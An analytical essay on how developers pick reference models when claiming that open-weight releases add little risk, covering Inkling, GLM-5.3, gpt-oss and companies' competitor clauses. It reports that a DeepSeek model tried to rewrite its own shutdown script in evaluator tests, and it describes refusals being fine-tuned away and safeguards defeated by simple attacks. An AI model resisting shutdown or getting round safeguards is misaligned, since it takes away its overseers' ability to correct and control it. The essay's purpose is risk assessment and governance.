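# Choosing the reference model for marginal-risk claims about open-weight releases

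## What a marginal-risk claim compares

Developers who want to publish an AI model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behavior, often argue that publication will do little harm because something comparable is already available. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, rather than absolute risk, the total risk from all sources.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab made such a claim in July 2026, when it published the weights of a large model called Inkling. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concluded that Inkling presented no "risk of material uplift beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". Uplift here means how much access to a model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the claim followed internal evaluations of weapons-related and hacking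 skills, trials by four outside organisations, and a study that used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to try to bring out the worst that Inkling could do.

The conclusion does not name the existing models it rests on, and the choice could matter a lot. The reference model is the one a developer cites as already comparable to its own. The model card compares Inkling with five named open-weight models, but mostly on general skills. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Inkling scored 63.8%, compared with 51.3% for Kimi K2.5 and 82.7% for GLM 5.2. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, Inkling would add something to what open models can already do if Kimi K2.5 were the best of them, but almost nothing if GLM 5.2 were already available.

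### Harm with the release, minus harm without it

Written out, the quantity in dispute is a difference between two expectations:

Marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Expected harm is the likelihood of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also defines risk in terms of likelihood and severity. One of its example limits is expressed as a difference: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

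Before a release, the developer has to estimate how much harm would occur with the model released and how much would occur without it. After the release, the first quantity becomes partly observable, though people still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came out in August 2026 with hacking skills that, in April, only a restricted closed model had shown. A few weeks later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little public evidence of harm had followed. After a run of critical software vulnerabilities came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by that judgement in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted being nervous about it.

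The second term never becomes visible at all. Nobody gets to watch the world in which the developer kept the weights private.

A marginal-risk claim uses an older model, the reference model, to estimate how much harm would occur without the release. The argument is that people who would misuse the new model would otherwise have used the older one and got about as far, so harm would be roughly the same with or without the release, and the marginal risk is close to zero. This assumes that those people could actually use the older model and that it is about as good at the harmful task.

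In practice, developers understandably compare test scores rather than harms. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable and advise companies to rely mainly on measured capabilities for now. Developers can therefore usually show only capability parity, meaning that two models perform equally well, within a stated margin, on tests of one hazard domain such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Inferring equal harm from capability parity requires further argument, and more of it when only one of the models is open-weight.

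### What publication changes

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. The largest models require a lot of hardware. The full version of Inkling, for example, needs at least two terabytes of graphics-processor memory, or sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, although a compressed version runs on less than a third of that memory and outside companies also host the model. The weights of a closed model stay private, and people can use it only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

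*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what follows from this difference. It lists five properties of open-weight models: broader access, easier customisation, the option of running the model on one's own hardware, no way for the developer to withdraw access, and little or no way to monitor use. A developer that regrets a release can ask download sites to remove the files, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made or stop them from sharing those copies. The operator of a closed model can, at least in theory, restrict a feature, ban an account or shut down the service.

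Some safeguards are part of the weights, chiefly the refusals that a model learns in training, and a user who has the weights can fine-tune them away. Others, such as request filters and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers and are not included in the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports tests by the evaluator Concordia AI in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active. The tests measured the model's own conduct, so the figures do not carry over directly to misuse by people, but they do suggest that a model can behave quite differently when hosted than when downloaded.

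Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users get around the safeguards of hosted services too. The size of the gap between open and closed models has to be measured, and it varies by model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with the maker of GLM-5.3.

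### Where the idea came from

Kapoor, Bommasani and several co-authors proposed the idea of marginal risk in a December 2023 policy brief. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the brief as urging people to consider the risk of open models relative to either closed models or existing technologies.

The call for this comparison was a response to studies that lacked it. In October 2023, researchers from MIT examined what a malicious user could learn from open language models about making pandemic pathogens, and they recommended against letting model weights spread. They did not check how much of the same information was available on the internet. In a post introducing their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues call this a cautionary tale and point to follow-up work by RAND and OpenAI, in which people using language models did not do significantly better than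 people using the internet alone. Those results cover models from 2023 and early 2024 and do not show what current models can do, but the need for a comparison does not depend on them.

The 2024 paper turned the idea into a procedure of six steps, which an analyst applies to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists in the absence of open models.
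3. Describe the defences that exist in the absence of open models.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Assess how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and defences looked weak. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024, two and a half years before a downloadable model could build working exploits on its own. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that a low marginal risk at one time does not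 prove that the risk will be low later.

The paper allows a range of baselines, a baseline being the state of the world, with its tools and models, against which added risk is measured. The comparison can be with pre-existing technologies, closed models "or other relevant reference points", and the baseline can be hypothetical. Steps 2 and 3, however, specify a world with no open models. That suited the policy question at the time, which was whether governments should restrict open models as a class. A developer deciding on a single release needs to know what one more open model adds to a world that already has many. Taken literally, steps 2 and 3 exclude comparison with another open-weight model, which is the comparison Thinking Machines Lab made for Inkling.

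The US government took up the idea the same year. An executive order of October 2023 had called for a report on open-weight models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) treats the risks of such models as marginal risks throughout. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify either restricting open weights or permanently ruling out restrictions. It recommended monitoring, including of how long capabilities take to appear in open models after they appear in leading closed ones.

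NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must differ in size between models with published weights and models without them. It must exceed the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from lesser AI models. It must also be a risk that future releases would add to the risk from weights already in circulation. The third condition includes existing open-weight models in the baseline, which Kapoor and colleagues had not clearly done. NTIA's stated reason was that nobody can un-release weights, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out.

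NTIA listed categories of things to compare open models with, but it did not say which closed model to use, how old a model may be, whether a heavily filtered service counts as much as a downloadable model, or how similar two models must be. The organisations that endorsed the approach also proposed different lists. Meta told the agency to compare open models with earlier technologies and closed models, GitHub proposed closed models plus what people can find in books and through web search, and the Center for Democracy and Technology added smaller models whose spread would be harder to control. NTIA also said that its use of marginal risk did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones already existed.

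DeepSeek chose its own reference models in its risk policy of 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, the company will compare each model it might publish with both the strongest downloadable model at the time and the leading closed models.

### Five ways in which candidates differ

A reference model can represent the world without the release well in one respect and poorly in another. The most obvious problem is timing, because strong open-weight models now arrive so often that a comparison can become outdated within weeks, as the release timeline in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, shows. Access to a model can also change after a developer has cited it. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported a possible change of this kind in July.

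| Difference | Why it bears on the comparison | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | A newer candidate may be stronger, and may have appeared only just before the decision | GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August (Lambert) |
| Licence | Terms bind lawful users, while misusers can ignore them | Meta restricted who could use LLaMA 1 in 2023, but the weights effectively became public (Kapoor and colleagues) |
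| Accessibility | A misuser gains nothing from a model that is out of reach | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders; anyone can download GLM-5.3 (Fasano and colleagues) |
| Hosting jurisdiction | A government can cut off or limit use from abroad | In July 2026 Beijing was weighing limits on overseas access to China's best open models (Popa) |
| Capability domain | Parity in one hazard domain does not establish parity in another | A US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, a finding about cyber alone (Fasano and colleagues) |

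These differences interact. Jurisdiction matters most for hosted services and for weights that are not yet public. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, the developer has lost control of them and export rules can work only at particular chokepoints. Licence terms matter a great deal to a company choosing a model for its products and probably very little to a criminal.

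### One release, four answers

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of reference model can matter. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model called Heron, and 100 people would attempt a certain cyberattack. Of these, 20 would succeed with Heron and 4 would succeed with no capable model. Every success causes the same damage, so we can measure the harm by counting successes.

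In the world without Heron, some share *q* of the attackers can use the reference model and succeed at its rate *s*. The rest are left with the 4% rate:

Successes without Heron = 100 × [*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × 0.04]

| Candidate | Situation | *q* | *s* | Successes without Heron | Added by Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Closed; as capable as Heron; account checks and filters stop three attackers in four | 0.25 | 0.20 | 8 | 12 |
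| Birch | Open-weight; a year old and weaker; has a research-only licence, which attackers ignore | 1 | 0.14 | 14 | 6 |
| Cedar | Open-weight; three weeks old; as capable as Heron | 1 | 0.20 | 20 | 0 |
| Dogwood | Hosted in one country only; as capable as Heron; half the attackers can get in | 0.5 | 0.20 | 12 | 8 |

Heron's marginal risk in the table ranges from 0 to 12 successful attacks, depending on the reference. A developer that looked only at test scores could compare Heron with Alder, Cedar or Dogwood and report zero marginal risk each time. That would be wrong for Alder and Dogwood, because many attackers cannot use them. Zero is correct for Cedar, but only for this attack. If 3 in 100 people could complete some biological task with Heron and 1 in 100 could with Cedar, Heron would add 2 successes per 100 people on that task.

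If all four candidate reference models exist at once, attackers will use the best one they can get, which is Cedar. Heron's developer therefore has good reason to cite Cedar, and the comparison accurately describes the cyber risk on release day. It does not establish whether Cedar was safe to publish, or whether a developer should be able to justify a release by citing a three-week-old model, particularly if Cedar's developer justified its own release by citing an earlier one.

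Some would compare a release with any strong model already in use, open or closed, because misusers will take help wherever they find it. Others would count only models with downloadable weights, since a closed model keeps its safeguards and its operator can withdraw it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported both comparisons in 2025 for the company's open-weight model gpt-oss. A stricter view is that a model can serve as the reference only if its own risk is acceptable. People on all sides also disagree about whether the baseline should stay fixed at one date or level of technology, or may move to include whatever is available when the developer decides.

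## The view that any strong model already in use counts

On this view, the fair reference is the strongest model already in use, whoever runs it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has little reason to care whether a model is open or closed, and will use the best tool they can get. If a closed model already serves them well, an equally capable open-weight model only gives them a second source of the same help, so the amount of harm stays roughly the same.

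The best argument for the view follows from the definition of marginal risk. Without the release, some people would still misuse closed models, and the harm they would cause belongs in the second term of the subtraction, E[harm | no release]. Leaving closed models out of the baseline would count that harm as part of the new release's marginal risk. In the Heron example, Heron adds 12 successful attacks when the only alternative is Alder, a closed model that a quarter of the attackers can use. Leaving Alder out would raise the figure to 16.

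The same example shows how the view can go wrong, because a comparison of capabilities alone would put the added risk at zero. A closed model must get some weight, but it should get full weight only if the people who would misuse the new model can get the same help from the closed one.

Some people who want to misuse a model can probably do so with a closed one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that customers can use fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's guardrails, and that people have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so someone with a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) may well find a closed model more convenient.

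Precedents from other industries are mixed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several others already handle may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, which AI developers mostly lack. The brief describes measuring risk against competitors as generally unusual. It is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival has killed more people.

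### How Concordia AI and Z.AI apply the comparison

Concordia AI and Z.AI developed the framework by Tse and colleagues together. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, is the developer of GLM-5.3, so one of the two organisations has a direct interest in how easy it is to publish weights. The framework recommends comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and proprietary models. If the release merely reproduces capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere", Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal. They then match the amount of scrutiny to the release's position relative to the best closed models:

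| Capability of the release | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with the closed frontier | Standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the closed frontier | Lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-model community |

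These levels determine how hard a developer should look for risks. Whether it should publish depends on a separate classification, which puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone according to its remaining risk. Developers should suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the framework defines as unacceptable, such as specified kinds of help with biological threats. The framework makes no exception for a red-zone model that closed rivals have already matched. Tse and colleagues therefore use closed models mainly to decide where to spend effort, rather than treating a matching closed model as permission to publish.

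Even for that purpose the yardstick has a weakness, because the rationale refers to cheap, accessible capabilities while the three levels refer to the closed frontier, and the two can differ widely. In April 2026 the closed frontier in hacking was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. An equally skilled open-weight model released that month would have matched the frontier and so qualified for the middle tier of scrutiny, even though it would have given everyone else an ability they had no other way to get. The framework also doesn't define how close to the frontier counts as level, and it assigns no tier to a model slightly below the frontier, which is probably a common case.

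The release of GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues offer as a good example of caution, illustrates another problem with this view. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. If any strong model in use counted in full, a developer could follow the same sequence and then cite its own hosted model as proof that publishing the weights added no risk. That would be wrong, because publication removes the controls on the hosted version. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by listing a change in release mode among the changes after which a developer should repeat its tests.

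### The same capability, a lower threshold

Elsewhere in the framework, Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross a risk threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only matches a closed one.

Their argument starts from four things that determine how dangerous a model is: where people deploy it, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights increases the danger from the first two. People can run the model in any setting, without the developer's monitoring. The model also becomes available at once to ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's, and no one can admit some of them and exclude others. These groups can also help one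 another. An ordinary user does not need to know how to remove a model's refusals if a professional team has already done it and uploaded the result.

Tse and colleagues would also judge a closed model as the provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it through fine-tuning. A capability that is tolerable in a monitored service can therefore be too dangerous to release with open weights.

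As a hypothetical example of the conflict, suppose that a 100-point test of some hazardous skill has a threshold of 80 for closed models and 65 for open ones, and that the best closed model scores 78, which is under its threshold. A new open-weight model that also scores 78 gets the middle tier of scrutiny because it is level with the frontier, yet it is 13 points over its own threshold. An open-weight model that scores 67 could count as well below the frontier and receive only a simplified evaluation, which may be the kind most likely to miss that this model has crossed its threshold too.

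The two parts of the framework would fit together better if both comparisons were based on how much help a misuser can actually obtain. The developer would then compare its own model, after worst-case testing, with the closed model as people can use it, safeguards included. Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and they cite OpenAI's gpt-oss study as an example. But they leave it out of the three levels, which refer only to capability relative to the closed frontier.

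The right gap between the two thresholds depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If they rarely stop a determined person, the gap shrinks and the case for citing closed models gets stronger. Tse and colleagues admit that the contrast is "less clean in practice" than in principle. Simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that Claude's safeguards are much stronger than GLM-5.3's, although tests of simple techniques are weak evidence about patient attackers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with treating a well-protected closed model as equivalent to a downloadable one.

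Better defences could also narrow the gap. Tse and colleagues think open weights may help defenders find flaws and build protections, which could allow higher thresholds over time, but only if defences improve faster than the models and the people who misuse them.

### What the competitor clauses allow

Several large developers of closed models have adopted related reasoning in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe works differently from the rest.

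Under this view, a company may relax its protections if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and OpenAI argued that the rival's release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, since strict safeguards take time and money and may not make the world much safer if a less protected alternative exists. They suspect that companies also worry about falling behind competitors, although no framework gives that as a reason.

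Anthropic's position has changed the most. Its 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that clause.

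The whole policy now uses the relative reasoning instead. Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on many developers, and that the world could become less safe if a responsible company paused alone. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the industry, and it declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company would not follow in practice, but it raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

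The other companies have changed less:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. In May 2026 the company added a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The rules for accepting risk in the newer document include no competitor clause. However, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the older clause appears to remain in force.
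- **Google DeepMind.** In February 2025 the company made its adoption of some protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it removed that line in September. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models are still among the factors that determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company considers the risk added by its own deployment "likely low".
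- **Microsoft.** Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still compares a model with available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". The wording is slightly looser than before: in 2025 this wider assessment fed into a model's risk rating, and now it "may also inform" the rating.
- **Amazon.** Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which dates from February 2025 and appears to be the latest version, asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond publicly available research or existing tools. The example it gives is internet search. Williams and colleagues think that "tools" might include other models.

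Companies also make the comparison at different stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an AI evaluation organisation, shows that OpenAI set its threshold for biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind relative to a world without generative AI. Under both frameworks, a model can cross the threshold no matter how many rivals' models crossed it first, and the company considers those rivals only when deciding how to respond. Amazon includes the comparison in the threshold itself. If competitors' models count as existing tools, a model that only matches them never crosses the threshold, and the company never has to state that the model is dangerous.

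| Framework | What the comparison can change | Does the comparison name open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards required once a model has a dangerous capability | No; it covers any other frontier developer |
| Anthropic | The decision to go ahead despite high risk across the industry | No; it covers "relevant competitors" |
| Google DeepMind | The safeguards on a deployed model and the security of its weights | Not by name, but "publicly available models" would include them |
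| Microsoft | The model's risk rating | Yes |
| Amazon | Whether the model crosses the threshold at all | No; it mentions research and tools |
| Tse and colleagues | The amount of scrutiny before an open-weight release | No; it names existing tools and proprietary models |

Only the framework by Tse and colleagues applies the comparison specifically to the publication of weights. The five companies' clauses are mainly about how well to protect a model that stays closed, and a company that relaxes its filters too far can tighten them again the following week. Publishing weights is permanent, so the same reasoning needs stronger support there. Google DeepMind does address publication directly, allowing weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. This test does not require a comparable model to exist.

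Security against theft is a partial exception to the distinction between the two kinds of claim. Guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can download equally capable ones. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this comparison with open models for security measures. They find it unclear whether companies may also make it for safety measures such as refusals and filters.

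### Three checks

Williams and colleagues say that before a company relaxes its safeguards on these grounds, it has to establish that the other model has the dangerous capability, that that model's safeguards are weaker, and that total risk would stay about the same. The frameworks they examined did not explain how the companies would do any of this.

Companies struggle to measure dangerous capabilities even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company often has to rely on model cards, research papers and press releases, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that are not comparable. Overestimating the rival's model is the dangerous error, because it makes the company's own model look less significant than it is. Companies occasionally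 evaluate each other's models, and Williams and colleagues note that this could help.

Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside. Developers keep some of them secret for security or competitive reasons, and a model's behaviour does not reveal everything its developer did before deployment. Two companies can also achieve similar protection by different methods, so the absence of a familiar safeguard does not show that protection is weak. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards. A company that underestimates its rival's protection will conclude too easily that it can reduce its own.

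Even with perfect information about the rival model, someone would still have to assess total risk and decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase, in OpenAI's wording, or a "small" one, in Anthropic's older clause. For deliberate misuse, the increase depends on whether the people concerned know about the other model and can easily switch to it. For accidents, total harm depends on how many users are exposed. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice or worsens a user's mental illness, a second model with the same fault will harm additional people, so the first model's existence does not excuse releasing the second.

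Risks from models' own behavior may also add up. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If a second model has the same chance and the two are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double. They also suggest that escaped models might interact and make matters worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They may be right about that comparison, but the calculation would apply to any additional model, open or closed.

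The companies reply that they would act only under certain conditions, of which OpenAI's are the most demanding. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to make one only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom, and share information to support that claim. Requiring more protective safeguards is useful because a company that slightly misjudges a rival's safeguards may still end up better protected.

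Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve the remaining risk before it deploys a model externally. For the most serious capability levels, that body must also have a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

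If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, its current rules require it to report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they do not make a rival's model easier to measure. In an appendix on its commitments related to competitors, Anthropic says it expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

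A developer can learn more about an open-weight reference model than a closed one, because it can download the open model and test it directly. It can also see that the open model has no compulsory filters or monitoring. With a closed reference, the developer may be able to test only what the service allows, and refusals can hide what the underlying model can do.

OpenAI's condition about staying more protective would also be very hard to meet when the reference model is closed. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer enforce filters, monitoring or account bans on it, so it could hardly claim to be more protective than a closed rival that still can, unless the rival's safeguards barely worked. If this condition, the strictest of the competitor clauses, were applied to weight releases, it would rule out most closed models as references and leave mainly other open-weight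 ones.

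## The view that only downloadable weights count

The operator of a closed model can step in when someone misuses it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that nobody oversees the use of an open-weight model in this way. People who hold this view conclude that only another open-weight model can be the reference for a new one, because nothing else gives a misuser a model without that oversight.

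Part of the argument is that a closed model's operator can add safeguards later. In the Heron example, account checks and filters kept three attackers in four away from the closed model Alder. Suppose instead that Alder starts with no effective checks, that its operator adds them three months after Heron's release, and that 100 people attempt the attack every quarter. On release day, every attacker can get the same help from Alder, so Heron appears to add nothing. Over the following year, however, Alder alone would lead to 44 successful attacks, 20 in the first quarter and 8 in each of the other three. Heron would lead to 80. The release-day comparison misses the 36 additional attacks. If the reference were an equally capable open-weight model, Heron would add no attacks at any point in the year, because nobody could add the checks to the reference model.

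This depends on operators using their powers. If they seldom act on misuse, or if people find new jailbreaks as fast as operators block the old ones, the closed model remains useful to attackers and should count for more.

The two views differ only on models between the best open one and the best closed one. On both views, a release weaker than existing open models adds little risk, and one stronger than every closed model adds some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the lead of closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. The gap is fairly narrow, but an ambitious developer of open models is quite likely to release a model that falls within it.

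Some services fall between open and closed. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, for example, lets customers fine-tune models whose weights stay on the provider's servers. The company argues that such a service allows more misuse than one that only answers prompts, but less than published weights do, because the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. If that is right, a model that people can fine-tune through a service is a better reference than one they can only prompt, though not a full substitute for downloadable weights.

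### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a detailed example of a developer comparing its release with other open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of text-only reasoning models, under a permissive licence in August 2025. It was the company's first open-weight release since 2019. OpenAI said it could do little about misuse once the weights were out, so it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies.

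OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. High is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and in biology it means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second question, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, which means comparing it with other open models.

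OpenAI assumed a strong attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it.

OpenAI's researchers played this attacker themselves. They trained the larger model to stop refusing, which brought refusals on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then produced one version to perform as well as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialised material, and another for hacking, with practice challenges. OpenAI kept these versions private. The researchers compared them with several other models, which had different roles:

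| Comparator | Role in the study | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight reference in biology from the start | No fine-tuning; jailbreak prompts to get past refusals |
| Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Open-weight references in biology, added partway through | The same |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Estimate of what an open model could do with web browsing | A search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 |
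| o3, without refusals | Closed reference in biology, and a marker for the High threshold | Web browsing enabled |
| o3, as sold | Only reference in cybersecurity | Refused 0.7% of the time |

OpenAI used o3 both as a baseline for the help that people could already get from a closed model and as a reference point for absolute risk. It had already judged o3 to be below High, so a version of gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 was presumably below High too.

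o3 was not the most dangerous closed model that OpenAI offered, however. In July 2025 the company had begun to treat another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A developer who thought that any strong model in use was a fair reference could have cited ChatGPT Agent and claimed an even smaller addition. OpenAI chose the more demanding comparison, and its choice makes sense if the main purpose of the closed model was to mark the threshold.

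### The biology scores

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. Tacit Knowledge is a set of multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model must work out why a laboratory procedure failed. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that are not available online, which experts wrote down after carrying them out themselves.

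These are the scores that OpenAI reported, in per cent:

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss fine-tuned | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3 without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 (refused) | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 |
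| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on all four tests, narrowly on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon and clearly on the two about failed procedures. On Tacit Knowledge, OpenAI's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, but its chart puts it 1.2 points behind, and the model card also ranks o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives the same 1.2-point gap and reports that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. That description fits Kimi K2, but DeepSeek R1-0528 scored seven points below gpt-oss.

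The comparison with open-weight models is less clear-cut. The best of them came within about a point of fine-tuned gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge and beat it by five points on Gryphon, a difference OpenAI considers within the noise. Gpt-oss led by about four points on ProtocolQA. It also led by seven points on TroubleshootingBench, a lead OpenAI found statistically significant.

On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss scored between the best open model and o3, which is closed. The release therefore added capability on these tests if only downloadable models count as references, but not if o3 also counts.

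I would take the TroubleshootingBench result more seriously than its size suggests.

A 7-point difference is only about four more correct answers out of 52. But the questions test practical knowledge that a model cannot look up, which makes them harder to pass from memory alone. gpt-oss still scored well below the 36.4% that OpenAI used as its expert benchmark.

The choice among open-weight models matters too. A misuser can download all three and use whichever is best at each task, so a fair comparison uses the highest open-weight score on each test. gpt-oss would have led by almost 13 points on ProtocolQA if compared only with Kimi K2, and by 8 points on Tacit Knowledge if compared only with Qwen3 Thinking. According to the model card, no single open model consistently beat the others.

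OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but "does not substantially advance the frontier". It did not say how large an advance would count as substantial. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that the results had contributed to its decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, it wrote instead that the results led the researchers to believe that the "net new harm" from the release was limited. Test scores support that claim less directly than they support a claim about capability.

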